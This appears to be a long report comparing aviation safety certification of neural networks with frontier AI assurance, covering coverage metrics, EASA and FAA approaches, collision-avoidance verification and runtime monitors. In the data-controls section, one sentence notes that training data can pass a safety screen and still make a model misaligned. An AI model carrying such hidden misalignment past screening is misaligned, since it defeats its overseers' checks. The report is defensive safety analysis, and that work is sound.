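Larger networks are similar. Their code repeats the same few operations and contains very few decisions. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that, for most of the networks they tested, one randomly chosen input was enough to run all the code. MC/DC requires somewhat more than running all the code, but it still concerns only the decisions in the code, and the network's behavior depends mainly on its weights.

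Gariel and colleagues, who worked on self-flying aircraft at the company Xwing, conclude that DO-178 does not work for trained networks, because developers cannot trace a requirement such as "detect other aircraft" to particular lines of code. They propose keeping careful records of the training data, the starting weights and the training program, so that anyone can reconstruct how a network came about. These records are useful when, for example, a developer needs to know which networks learned from a faulty batch of images. But they only show where the weights came from and don't link them to a purpose, as aviation does for code.

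*Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, by the NASA researcher Goodloe, places the difficulty earlier, in writing the specification. Goodloe argues that assurance depends on "actionable specifications", statements of what a system must do that are precise enough to check. Engineers often turn to machine learning because they can't write one. A team may have many gigabytes of labelled bird photographs and still be unable to specify what makes a bird a hummingbird.

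Some networks do have such a specification. Goodloe's example is ACAS Xu, a system that warns of possible mid-air collisions and advises how to avoid them. Engineers already know how to build collision avoidance by conventional means, so they can state what a network doing the same job must do. According to Gariel and colleagues, researchers have mathematically proved certain properties of networks that approximate ACAS Xu, such as that all inputs in a region lead to the same output. Gariel and colleagues add that these methods don't scale well to the large networks used for vision, and that a property like "works in all weather" is very hard to state formally.

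The three properties can also be established separately. Daw and Holloway describe a neural network that monitors the health of a battery in an aircraft's power supply. The available data were not representative enough to fully establish intent and correctness, but the team was able to show innocuity. The harm a component can do depends on what its output is connected to, and a battery monitor has a narrow job. Innocuity is much harder to show for a general-purpose model that writes code and gives medical advice.

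### Neuron coverage

If the behavior is in the network rather than the code, testers could try measuring how much of the network they have exercised. Pei and colleagues proposed this in 2017 under the name neuron coverage. A neuron here is a small unit of the network that combines its inputs into one number and passes it on. It counts as covered if its output goes above a chosen threshold in at least one test:

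neuron coverage = neurons that exceed the threshold in some test / all neurons

By this measure, the single input that ran all the code covered less than 10% of the neurons. The researchers then built a tool that altered images both to activate more neurons and to make several similar networks disagree. It found thousands of errors. For example, one driving network correctly turned left in the original image but turned right, into the guardrail, when the image was slightly darker. However, the disagreement between networks exposed these errors, so the tool's success is little evidence of whether neuron coverage itself is a good measure of testing.

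Later results were discouraging. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered close to 100% of a network's neurons, and reports that some faulty behavior was still undetected. The coverage score also depends heavily on the activation threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy network of six neurons in which the same test gives 67% coverage with the threshold at 0 and 17% with it at 0.75.

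Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 sets of tests for eight networks to see whether deliberately raising neuron coverage improved the tests. Higher coverage correlated strongly with finding more defects in only 2 of 64 results, and the relationship was negative in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the test images less realistic. They warn against making coverage the goal, though they don't call it useless.

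Researchers have tried to improve on neuron coverage. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tests several measures, including an adaptation of MC/DC to networks, partly on TaxiNet, a network designed to help an aircraft steer on the ground. The best-regarded successor, NLC, appeared in 2023. It uses no threshold and measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary, separately and together.

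But *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) points out that more tests can lower an NLC score. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two tests that produce +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. NLC's designers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests, varying by up to about 10% in the paper's experiments. NLC also has no maximum score, so testers can't use it to decide when they have tested enough.

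Most of this work used image networks. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of coverage measures on language models, including GPT-2 and LLaMa. The measures were fairly good indicators of whether a set of tests was varied, but close to worthless for finding errors. Inputs that made the model fail increased coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with random noise. The models are small by the standards of 2026, but it is hard to see why the measures would do better on larger ones, where they also take more computation.

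These failures likely occur because neuron coverage adapts the measurement used for code but lacks the traceability behind it. An engineer who finds a line of flight code that never ran during testing can look up the requirement it serves and write the missing test, or delete the line. Nobody can look up the purpose of a neuron that never activated. Even in ordinary software, Harel-Canada and colleagues note, coverage alone may be a poor guide to how many defects a set of tests will find.

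### The eight steps for a frontier model

The eight steps become hard to apply to a frontier model well before anyone measures coverage. The environment of an altitude hold can be described in a document, but that of a chat model includes anyone with an internet connection, and few of those people are trained to use it. Requirements are also hard to specify. Developers publish descriptions of how their models should behave, but much of the content, such as being honest or avoiding harm, takes judgment to apply, unlike a tolerance of 100 feet.

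Engineers can at least begin a hazard analysis. In HAZOP, an established method, they go through a system's outputs and ask what would happen if each were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that for AI the list may need additions such as "is a lie", "is biased" or "is offensive". The answers still depend on who is using the output, since a false drug dose does no harm in a detective novel but could kill a patient in a hospital.

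When a system's environment is unknown, engineers can plan for the worst case. Nuclear engineers define a "design basis", a set of extreme events that a plant must withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami. International commitments on AI safety similarly concentrate on hostile users and catastrophic harms. Bloomfield and Rushby object that nobody has explained how these cases were chosen, and doubt that anyone could list enough such events to cover the uses of AI. They also worry that small harms, repeated on a vast scale, will escape attention. Without a settled list of hazards, developers have nothing definite to validate safety requirements against.

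A narrower use removes many of these difficulties. A hospital that wants a model only to summarize discharge letters can describe the setting, list hazards such as a summary that omits an allergy, and write safety requirements for them. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore expect application developers to do the first five steps, and they want model makers to work out which general claims about a model would help those developers most.

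Even with a narrower use, the hospital still has no specification to verify the model against. It also can't partition the model by separating the weights that deal with allergies from those that write limericks, because the same weights contribute to both. Unless interpretability research solves these problems, the hospital has to rely on tests and on safeguards outside the model, and its safety argument can only be as strong as those tests and safeguards.

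A proposal called "guaranteed safe AI" is an attempt to restore the chain with mathematics. It combines a formal safety specification, a model of the world, and a verifier that checks the AI system's behavior against them. Bloomfield and Rushby treat it as a partial exception to their complaint that AI safety plans ignore critical systems engineering, but they find that it covers only the environment, the safety requirements and verification, three of their eight steps. It omits or leaves implicit hazard analysis, the validation of requirements and the overall assurance case, which they consider the most important and failure-prone parts. Without these, the specification could be wrong and the verifier could still prove that the system satisfies it.

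### Where aircraft accidents come from

How much this objection matters depends on whether Bloomfield and Rushby are right that verification failures have never caused an accident in a modern aircraft.

The claim is partly a matter of definition. Verification compares a product with its requirements, so a crash in circumstances the requirements did not cover counts almost automatically as a requirements fault. Some failures could reasonably be called either a software bug or a missing requirement. In 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 pitched up without a command after leaving Perth because software in a sensor unit had started using data from an accelerometer that had failed years earlier. The crew landed safely, so this was an incident and not an accident. Australian investigators found that the tests had missed the problem because the test requirements did not include this combination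 of failures.

The claim also doesn't show that makers could safely verify their software less carefully. Dupuy and Leveson found real errors with extra tests, and the record may contain no accidents caused by verification failures simply because verification catches such errors in time.

With those qualifications, the claim is plausible, and its lesson for conventional aircraft is useful. Once an industry knows how to check its products against their requirements, the remaining danger lies mostly in the requirements. AI has not reached that stage. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say that current machine learning components are unreliable enough to be a significant source of failures in the systems that use them. AI developers therefore have to worry both that a model won't do what they intended and that their intentions were wrong.

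### Accidents without a broken part

Some accidents happen even though every component works as specified. For example, suppose an engine loses power while the autopilot is holding altitude. As the airplane starts to sink, the autopilot raises the nose to stay at the selected altitude. This slows the airplane, so the autopilot raises the nose further, and eventually the wings may stall. The autopilot has met its requirement throughout, and an engineer who examined only the autopilot would find nothing wrong with it. Airliners have warnings and protections against this because someone considered the autopilot, the engines and the pilots together.

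The sociologist Charles Perrow called such events "normal accidents" and traced them to interactive complexity and tight coupling. In a system with interactive complexity, parts affect each other in ways nobody planned or can easily see. Tight coupling leaves little time or slack to stop one problem from causing the next. Bloomfield and Rushby count Air France 447 as a normal accident. In 2009, ice blocked the airplane's speed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected as designed, and the confused crew stalled the airplane, which crashed into the sea. The blocked sensors were a fault, but a survivable one. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that safety devices can make things worse if they add complexity and coupling.

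Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed a hazard analysis method for this kind of accident called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls what, including pilots, managers and regulators as well as machines. They then go through the commands in the diagram and ask when each would be dangerous. For instance, a command to raise the nose might be missing when the airplane needs it, arrive too late, or continue for too long. Finally, they look for what could cause these problems, including causes that involve no broken part, such as a pilot who thinks the autopilot is in a different mode.

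STPA can be applied to AI systems without examining the network's internals. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Jatho and colleagues applied it to a system that monitors drug prescriptions and a face recognition system used in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognized hazards in both. The hazards arose from how the systems interacted with the people and institutions around them. Even with a complete explanation of every weight in the face recognition network, a police force would not know what happens when an officer trusts a match too much.

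## How aviation regulators treat neural networks

Aircraft makers want to use neural networks to find runways, spot other aircraft and advise pilots. Like AI companies, they can't trace a network's weights to requirements, so regulators have had to decide what to accept instead. EASA has written a new process based on evidence about data and training, while the FAA is deciding what to require one project at a time. Both agencies are starting with functions whose failure would do limited harm.

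### Learning assurance step by step

EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for its process of justifying confidence in a component whose behavior comes from training data. It developed the idea with Daedalean, a Swiss company working on camera-based systems for aircraft. Engineers usually draw an aircraft project as a V that runs down from the requirements to the code and back up through the tests. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) describes a W instead. Durand, Dubois and Moss explain in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that developers train and check the network in the first V, then build it into the aircraft's equipment and verify it again in the second.

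Durand and colleagues use the example of a network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. Its developers first define the operational design domain, the conditions under which the network is specified and approved to operate. These include locations, weather, times of day and runway types, along with how often each occurs. If the domain covers only daylight, the network is not approved for night landings, even if it could handle them well.

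The domain determines what data developers need. EASA expects them to show that the data are representative of the domain and cover all of it. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), one approach EASA suggests is to divide the domain into boxes and check how much data each contains. If developers split each parameter into ten ranges, three parameters give 1,000 boxes, but ten parameters give 10 billion. No company could collect images for all of them, so developers have to argue that the conditions in some boxes can't occur or that neighboring boxes are alike.

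Next, the developers choose the network's layout and training method, and train it. Durand and colleagues, like Gariel and colleagues, would have them keep the records needed to repeat the training. They would also have a separate quality team keep one set of test images that the developers never see. Developers who can see the test images may tune the network to them, even unintentionally.

The hidden images help to show that the network generalizes, meaning that it performs about as well on new inputs as on the ones it learned from. EASA wants a numerical bound on the difference. A standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, applies when the developers test a finished network on *n* new images drawn at random from the domain. With 95% confidence:

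true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln 20 / 2*n*)

If the network gets 1% of 10,000 images wrong, its true error rate is at most about 2.2%. With a million images, the limit falls to about 1.1%.

This is an average over the whole domain, so it can hide a serious weakness. If 1% of the images show snow-covered runways, a network that misses all of them and gets everything else right has an error rate of only 1%. EASA therefore also asks for evidence that the network is stable and robust throughout the domain, including in rare conditions. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), a paper on collision avoidance, concludes that statistical testing alone can't meet EASA's objectives, because no finite set of tests covers a large input space.

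In the second V, engineers convert the trained network to run on the aircraft's hardware and verify it there, since the conversion can change its outputs slightly. They also independently check the earlier data and training work. The project then returns to the ordinary process of verifying the system against its requirements.

EASA sets objectives and leaves applicants to choose their own tools for meeting them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) says that how to achieve these objectives is an open question. A two-year research project for EASA produced a guide to choosing methods for checking data, but an applicant still has to persuade the agency that its chosen method is good enough.

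### Explanations and levels of authority

EASA also requires explainability. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes this as the information that users, organizations and authorities need to understand a system's purpose, limits, assumptions and outputs. This is different from explaining what each weight does. A pilot may need to know that the runway detector's confidence is low because of fog, but not which neurons responded to the fog.

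Durand and colleagues would go further and certify a network without examining its inner workings. They would measure how well it works across its domain, much as engineers qualify hardware. They argue that there are too many network designs, changing too quickly, for regulators to certify each from the inside, and that allowing only interpretable networks would sacrifice performance that could make flying safer. Explanations of a network's inner layers might help developers find faults but would not be part of the case for approval.

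This is easier to accept for the runway detector than for a general-purpose model, because the detector is a small part of a larger system and doesn't operate the aircraft's controls directly. Conventionally certified components limit and monitor its output.

The amount of human involvement matters too. EASA divides AI systems into four levels:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyzes information automatically, with no direct user and no link to a decision |
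| 1 | Assists a person with information, analysis or decisions |
| 2 | Works with a person and can decide or act automatically under that person's oversight |
| 3 | Operates with limited or no human intervention in real time |

These levels describe a system's authority, whereas design assurance levels describe how much harm its failure could do. An AI system that adjusts cabin lights on its own has a lot of authority but could do little harm, while one that only advises a pilot during an emergency could contribute to a crash. EASA also warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, because people may trust a system too much or too little. The person needs a workable role, with suitable training, alerts and a way to override the system.

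### European rules and an unfinished standard

EASA's process is still guidance, but the agency took the first step toward rules on 10 November 2025 with NPA 2025-07, a proposal that contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA wrote it in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Levels 1 and 2.

Public comments closed in March 2026. EASA had not published its responses by 10 September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reported that EASA planned to publish a second proposal in 2026, which would apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation.

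The guidance has meanwhile moved ahead of the rules. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI, which covers Level 3 for the first time. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a score, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules. The comment period closed in August.

Applicants also need an industry standard that does for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary software. SAE International, a US-based engineering association, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write one, under the two names ARP6983 and ED-324. The committee's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that treats a model and its data processing as a single unit, called a "machine learning constituent". The draft applies learning assurance inside that unit and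 conventional engineering outside it.

The first issue of the standard will cover only supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the right answer, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. It will apply only up to design assurance level C, where the worst effect of a failure is "major", with corresponding limits for air traffic systems. Developers won't be able to use it for functions rated level A or B in the hazard analysis.

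The committee presents this limit as a precaution against the uncertainties of a new technology. The amount of testing required also supports the limit. In an illustrative hazard analysis by Durand and colleagues, failing to detect a runway is a level C failure, which may happen at most once in 10,000 approaches. About 30,000 representative approaches without a failure would support that figure with 95% confidence, which is feasible, at least in simulation. A catastrophic failure may happen at most once in a billion approaches, and supporting that figure with the same confidence would take about 3 billion approaches without a failure.

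On one slide, the committee writes that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This is very different from the tradition of tracing every line of code to a purpose. This view is defensible for functions where some errors are tolerable and testers can count them, but it would be a weak basis for judging a level A function safe.

The standard, ED-324, is late. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. In June 2026, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) gave the target as December 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists ED-324 among the standards in development. A second issue of the standard is to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a target of June 2027 for a preliminary report on what that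 would require.

### The FAA separates learned AI from learning AI

The FAA set out its approach in its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. The roadmap's most useful distinction is between learned AI, which finishes training before approval and stays fixed in service, and learning AI, which keeps changing as it operates.

A runway detector with frozen weights is learned AI. Its maker can collect images from real landings and train a better version, but the new version needs its own safety assurance before it flies. If the detector instead adjusted its weights after every landing, two aircraft that left the factory with identical software would soon have different networks, neither of which the FAA had approved. The agency says assurance would then have to cover the learning process, perhaps through continuous monitoring or repeated certification. The FAA gives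 this work lower priority, and in 2024 it expected the work to remain at an early research stage for more than three years.

The FAA acknowledges that the links between requirements and implementation are broken even for learned AI. It proposes treating the trained network separately from the software and hardware that run it. The network is a mathematical function, which needs new methods of assurance. The software and hardware are conventional, so engineers can trace them to the network's definition, although not from there to the purpose of the aircraft system. This tracing would catch a programmer's mistake in copying the network onto a flight computer, but not a mistake the network had learned.

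For the network itself, the FAA is considering the Overarching Properties of intent, correctness and innocuity. It calls innocuity the largest challenge, because designers don't know what unexpected behaviors a learned system may have. This also complicates the usual failure analysis, in which engineers list the ways a part can fail and work out the effects of each, because they can't list failures they can't identify.

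The FAA suggests gaining experience where mistakes would do less harm, beginning with functions whose failure would have only minor effects and using experimental aircraft and small drones as early test beds. It says level D may be appropriate for small drones even when a system could lead to a loss of control, which would be catastrophic on an airliner. It also says harmonized methods for highly critical learned systems "might be possible in three to five years", or between 2027 and 2029.

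The roadmap also has a principle against personifying AI. The FAA would not call an AI system a copilot or crew member, because such language can blur who is responsible for the system and lead pilots to expect it to fail the way a person would. Responsibility stays with the designer unless the law assigns it elsewhere.

EASA and the FAA differ mainly in when they write guidance. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes EASA as writing a general framework first and refining it through use, and the FAA as working with applicants first and writing guidance afterward. Companies learn earlier from EASA what they will have to show, but EASA has to write objectives before it knows whether anyone can meet them. The FAA bases its requirements on real projects, but companies have little to plan around until enough of those projects have finished.

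Regulators also disagree about whether the existing rules are adequate for learned AI. The FAA expects its goal-based regulations on aircraft systems to be adequate and sees the gap in the detailed guidance beneath them. The UK CAA's *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, a document on a special condition for machine learning, finds the specifications for small airplanes themselves inadequate. This difference may matter little in practice, because the FAA also plans to use special conditions to record what it requires of individual projects.

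In its roadmap, the FAA planned drafts of two policy documents for the end of 2024 and papers on particular uses of AI for early 2026. It gave no date for an advisory circular. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts, so it is unclear whether the agency had finished the planned documents or delayed them. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, evaluates current verification methods and still describes uncertainty about how to certify these technologies with confidence.

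### What is flying now

There is no sign that any regulator had certified a neural network for a safety-critical function on an airliner by late 2026. In November 2024, Luettig and colleagues wrote that commercial aircraft contained no AI components, even in their entertainment systems. In September 2026, EASA still described AI assistance for aircrew as something the industry was exploring. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reports that AI supports many airline operations but is not yet used in safety-critical roles.

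Research has gone further than certified products. Christensen and colleagues cite work showing that machine learning can fit conventional development processes up to level C for selected functions, such as a network that classifies runway signs. This work demonstrates a method, and an aircraft maker would still have to get such a function approved.

Luettig and colleagues applied both regulators' approaches to a network called ADIMA, which identifies the lights connected to an aircraft computer. LEDs of different colors have different current-voltage curves, which the network learns to recognize. In cabin lighting, confusing two colors has no effect on safety. But if the system mistakes another device for an LED and powers it as one, it could start a fire, which the team classed as catastrophic.

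The team showed that it had followed EASA's development process and met key objectives. Many other objectives didn't apply, because EASA wrote them for systems that work with people and ADIMA has no human user. The team also used the Overarching Properties and found several "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a safety argument. The exercise suggests that, even for a system that only has to recognize lights, following a development process and arguing that the resulting system is safe can reveal different problems.

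### Proving things about a collision avoidance network

ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system that Goodloe used as an example of a clear specification, is much better suited to mathematical proof than most networks. It is the drone version of ACAS X, a planned replacement for the system that warns airline pilots of possible collisions. In its horizontal form, the system can advise a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or report that there is no conflict. Engineers used an optimization method to score each option in advance for each situation. The system looks up the scores for the current situation and chooses the option with the best one.

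The table is too large for a typical aircraft computer. According to Christensen and colleagues, the raw calculations for ACAS X take up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers reduced the horizontal table by a factor of about 180, but it still exceeded 2 gigabytes, and a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. So researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the table in much less space. An early version used 45 networks, each with 300 neurons between its inputs and outputs and about 13,000 adjustable numbers.

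In 2017, researchers published Reluplex, a tool for proving statements about such networks. It works on neurons that pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. A network with two such neurons shows the idea:

*y* = max(0, *x* − 1) − max(0, *x* − 3)

Suppose that an output above 2 would be dangerous. Testing can check only some values of *x*, but a proof can cover them all by considering which neurons are active:

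| Input | First neuron | Second neuron | Output *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* up to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *x* from 1 to 3 | *x* − 1 | 0 | *x* − 1, which is at most 2 |
| *x* above 3 | *x* − 1 | *x* − 3 | 2 |

The second neuron can't be active without the first, so these cases cover every possible input, and the output never exceeds 2. Within each case, the network's output follows a straight line, which makes it easy to analyze.

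With 300 neurons, there can be up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids most of them by splitting a neuron into its active and inactive cases only when it has to. Researchers used it to check ten properties of the early ACAS Xu networks. One was that a network should never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and flying toward the drone.

Christensen and colleagues conclude that Reluplex made proof practical for small networks, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with network size. Faster methods estimate the range of outputs a network could produce, but the estimate is sometimes too rough to settle the question. The paper cites a comparison of methods for air-to-air collision avoidance, which found no tool that could handle large networks and was also complete, meaning it could settle every question given enough time.

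One team combined the approaches, using a fast tool first and slower ones for whatever it left undecided. The team still had 304,000 regions to check, even after fixing the speeds of both aircraft and considering only one value for the time to closest approach. Christensen and colleagues instead compare the network with the table at every point on a grid and store corrections outside the network wherever the two differ. This guarantees the right answer at the grid points, but not necessarily between them.

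A proof about a network also does not show whether the sensors have measured the other aircraft's position correctly, or whether the drone will turn as advised. For simplified versions of the system, some researchers have proved properties of the whole loop, in which the network's advice changes the aircraft's path and the new path changes the next advice.

Frontier models are far too large for exhaustive proofs of this kind. Even with faster tools, engineers would lack a precise definition of correct behavior to check the models against. The ACAS Xu networks have a table that gives the right answer for each situation, and engineers can write a property such as "never report clear of conflict here" in terms of distances and angles. Nobody has a table of the right answers to everything a person might ask a chat model, or a formula that identifies dishonest answers.

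### The dispute over the FAA's air traffic tool

Some uses of AI in aviation fall outside aircraft certification. The FAA also runs air traffic control in the United States, and in 2026 it was introducing an AI tool called SMART to help manage traffic. On 13 October that year, 23 Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review the tool.

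Johnsson (2026) reports in *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool* that the lawmakers sent a letter requesting a review of how the FAA had assessed the risks of the tool, SMART, and how it planned to introduce it in control towers and airline operations centers. They were concerned that SMART might interfere with experienced controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information", meaning present invented information as fact. The letter doesn't establish that SMART has made such an error or that the FAA assessed it badly.

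Boeing has to convince the FAA to approve a new airliner, but the FAA is introducing SMART itself. Because the FAA is also the country's aviation safety regulator, the lawmakers turned to an outside auditor. The FAA's roadmap doesn't address this conflict, because it covers aircraft and related systems and leaves the agency's other uses of AI to a separate strategy.

### What frontier developers could borrow

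Freezing is the easiest practice to transfer. A company can fix a model's weights, evaluate that version and release exactly what it evaluated. But the freeze has to cover more than the weights, because a chat model can behave differently when its maker changes its standing instructions, connects it to a new tool or gives it a memory of past conversations. An aircraft maker would treat any of these as a change to the system, and an AI company could do the same, although it could not freeze the web pages that a model reads while it works.

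AI companies could also usefully adopt aviation's data controls by recording which data went into each version and having a separate team keep test questions away from developers, as Durand and colleagues propose for runway images. Showing that the training data are good is much harder, because people can read only a tiny part of them. Anthropic researchers also found in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Careful records would help a company trace such a problem afterward but would not reveal it beforehand.

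Aviation's approach to change management is harder to apply to AI companies. The FAA accepts that makers can update a learned system less often if they must assure every new version, and it wants the effort to be proportionate to the change. AI companies update their models often and compete on speed, so they would need a reasoned way to decide which earlier results still hold after each update.

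The aviation methods exclude much of what frontier developers do. The first issue of ED-324 covers only supervised learning, but companies also train frontier models with reinforcement learning. An AI agent that works for hours without anyone watching resembles EASA's Level 3, which EASA began to address only in 2026. Nobody has done a hazard analysis that would place a general-purpose model at level C or below in all its uses.

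Learning assurance depends most of all on a bounded domain. The runway detector's makers can list the conditions it will operate in, collect images to match and forbid its use in any others. A chat model's domain has no such limits, so no one can sensibly divide it into boxes and count the data in each. A company can prohibit some uses, but a prohibited request may look the same as a permitted one. For example, a novelist, a worried parent and someone planning a murder might all ask how a poison works.

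The task also has to be measurable. A runway is either in the image or it isn't, so two people checking the detector's answers would nearly always agree. Two doctors may disagree about whether a model gave good medical advice, and two lawyers about whether it summarized a contract fairly. Without an agreed definition of an error, a developer can still calculate a generalization bound, but the bound applies to whatever the developer's graders counted as errors.

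## Placing understood safeguards around a component that is not understood

Engineers who can't show that a network is safe can still limit the harm it can do. In the landing example, conventional equipment checks the runway detector's output before it affects the flight. Bloomfield and Rushby base a general approach to AI on this kind of arrangement. They hold that safety should depend only on components people thoroughly understand. Since nobody can currently understand a learned component that well, they would rely on simpler guards around it.

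Since before modern AI, companies that build critical systems have often wanted to use ordinary commercial software, or software whose history nobody recorded, known in the field as "software of uncertain pedigree". They can't examine it as closely as flight software, so they surround it with parts they have examined. Bloomfield and Rushby treat neural networks in much the same way.

### Dependability and trustworthiness

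Bloomfield and Rushby call their approach the dependability perspective. They contrast it with the trustworthiness perspective, in which developers seek assurance of the AI itself through careful training, testing, analysis and built-in restrictions. EASA's learning assurance is closer to the trustworthiness perspective, since it uses the network's data, training and tests to justify confidence in it.

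Safety arguments can fall anywhere between the two, depending on how much they rely on the AI. Suppose a delivery drone has to stay out of an airport's airspace. In a pure dependability argument, the company assumes that the AI pilot could head for the airport on any flight, so the safeguard has to stop it every time. In a pure trustworthiness argument, the company claims that the AI pilot will stay away by itself. In between, the company might have good evidence that the AI pilot heads for the airport on at most one in 1,000 flights, and that the safeguard misses at most one in 10,000 of those attempts. The drone would then enter the airspace on at most one in 10 million flights. Without relying on the AI pilot at all, the company could claim only one in 10,000 with the same safeguard.

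Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, describe a shift along this spectrum from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI". A self-driving car contains plenty of conventional engineering that can constrain its AI. A product that consists of a language model and some instructions contains very little, so its developers concentrate on making the model behave well. Bloomfield and Rushby think this shift is in the wrong direction, and they call the alignment of opaque models an intractable problem.

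That verdict is stronger than their argument requires. If developers can't prove that a model behaves well, they need safeguards, but they may still be able to improve the model. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves call such improvements welcome and necessary. In the drone example, a better AI pilot would give the safeguard fewer chances to fail.

### A controller, a monitor, a switch and a backup

Runtime assurance is the engineering term for this kind of checking during operation. In a typical design, a complex controller, which may contain a neural network, controls the aircraft in normal operation. A monitor compares the controller's commands or the aircraft's state with a safety limit. If the aircraft is about to cross the limit, a switch gives control to a simple backup, which might level the wings or fly home. The monitor, switch and backup are small enough for engineers to assure by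 conventional methods.

In 2017, the standards organization ASTM published F3269, a standard practice for safely limiting the flight behavior of drones that contain complex functions. Bloomfield and Rushby cite it as an industry guideline that endorses runtime checking.

Airliners have long used a related idea called flight-envelope protection. An airplane's flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. On an Airbus A320, a pilot who pulls the stick all the way back will not normally stall the airplane, because the flight computers keep the wings below the angle at which they would lose lift. This protection doesn't depend on why the pilot pulled back, so it could also work if a neural network gave the command.

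Bloomfield and Rushby's clearest example is a geofence, a boundary around the airspace that a drone may use. Conventional navigation and guidance systems can locate the drone and turn it back without information about how the AI chose its route.

The monitor must act before the drone reaches the boundary. Suppose the drone flies at 20 meters per second, the monitor and switch take one second to react, and the backup slows the drone by 4 meters per second every second. The drone then needs this much room to stop:

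20 × 1 + 20² / (2 × 4) = 70 meters

The monitor's limit must therefore be at least 70 meters inside the real boundary, with an extra allowance for wind and navigation errors. A wider margin is safer, but it leaves less usable airspace and causes more unnecessary interventions.

The whole system is safer than the AI inside it only if the safeguards meet certain conditions. The limit must cover the harm in question. A geofence, for example, doesn't protect a person standing inside it. The backup must be able to recover from every situation in which it might take over. A fault in the AI's computer must not be able to disable the monitor, so engineers partition the two. Each safeguard must also not create more danger than it removes.

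The Boeing 737 MAX failed the last condition because its software pushed the nose down when a faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. A safeguard can also disappear when it is most needed. On Air France 447, ice blocked the speed sensors, and the computers turned off their protection against stalling because it relied on the same measurements.

### Safety nets for collision avoidance

A "safety net" contains a list of every situation in which the network is known to give the wrong answer, along with the right answer, whereas a monitor usually has to detect danger as it develops. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues published a systematic study of safety nets for the collision avoidance networks described earlier, which compress a very large table of advice.

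In flight, the software first checks the list of corrections for the current situation. If the situation is not listed, the software uses the network's advice. Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for two simplified open-source systems, HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations checked for each network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
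| Average share that the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of all networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of all corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

Both systems would fit on a current flight computer, but a version of ACAS X that used only tables would need at least 4 gigabytes of memory. Each answer took less than a tenth of a millisecond on a desktop computer, and the system has to update its advice only about once a second.

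The VCAS networks gave the wrong advice in roughly 800,000 situations, and the safety net corrects all of them. A worse network would need a longer list of corrections, but the combined system would still match the table. The researchers could therefore choose the network's design purely to save memory. The best designs had three to five hidden layers with about 50 to 100 neurons each. Training the networks only to pick the best advice, rather than to reproduce every option's score, typically cut corrections at least tenfold in smaller networks.

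The researchers trained and tested the networks on the same data because the goal was to memorize the table, which contained every situation on the grid. Testing on training data is normally a serious mistake, because a network can memorize its training examples and then fail on new ones. Christensen and colleagues argue that the approach satisfies EASA's demand for a bound on how much worse a network performs on new inputs, because there are no new inputs on the grid.

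A real encounter usually falls between grid points, and the software then uses the nearest one. HCAS has only 41 values for the other aircraft's bearing, about one every nine degrees. The original tables instead blend the scores of neighboring points, so the safety net's advice can differ from the original system's between grid points. The guarantee doesn't cover whether rounding to the nearest point is safe.

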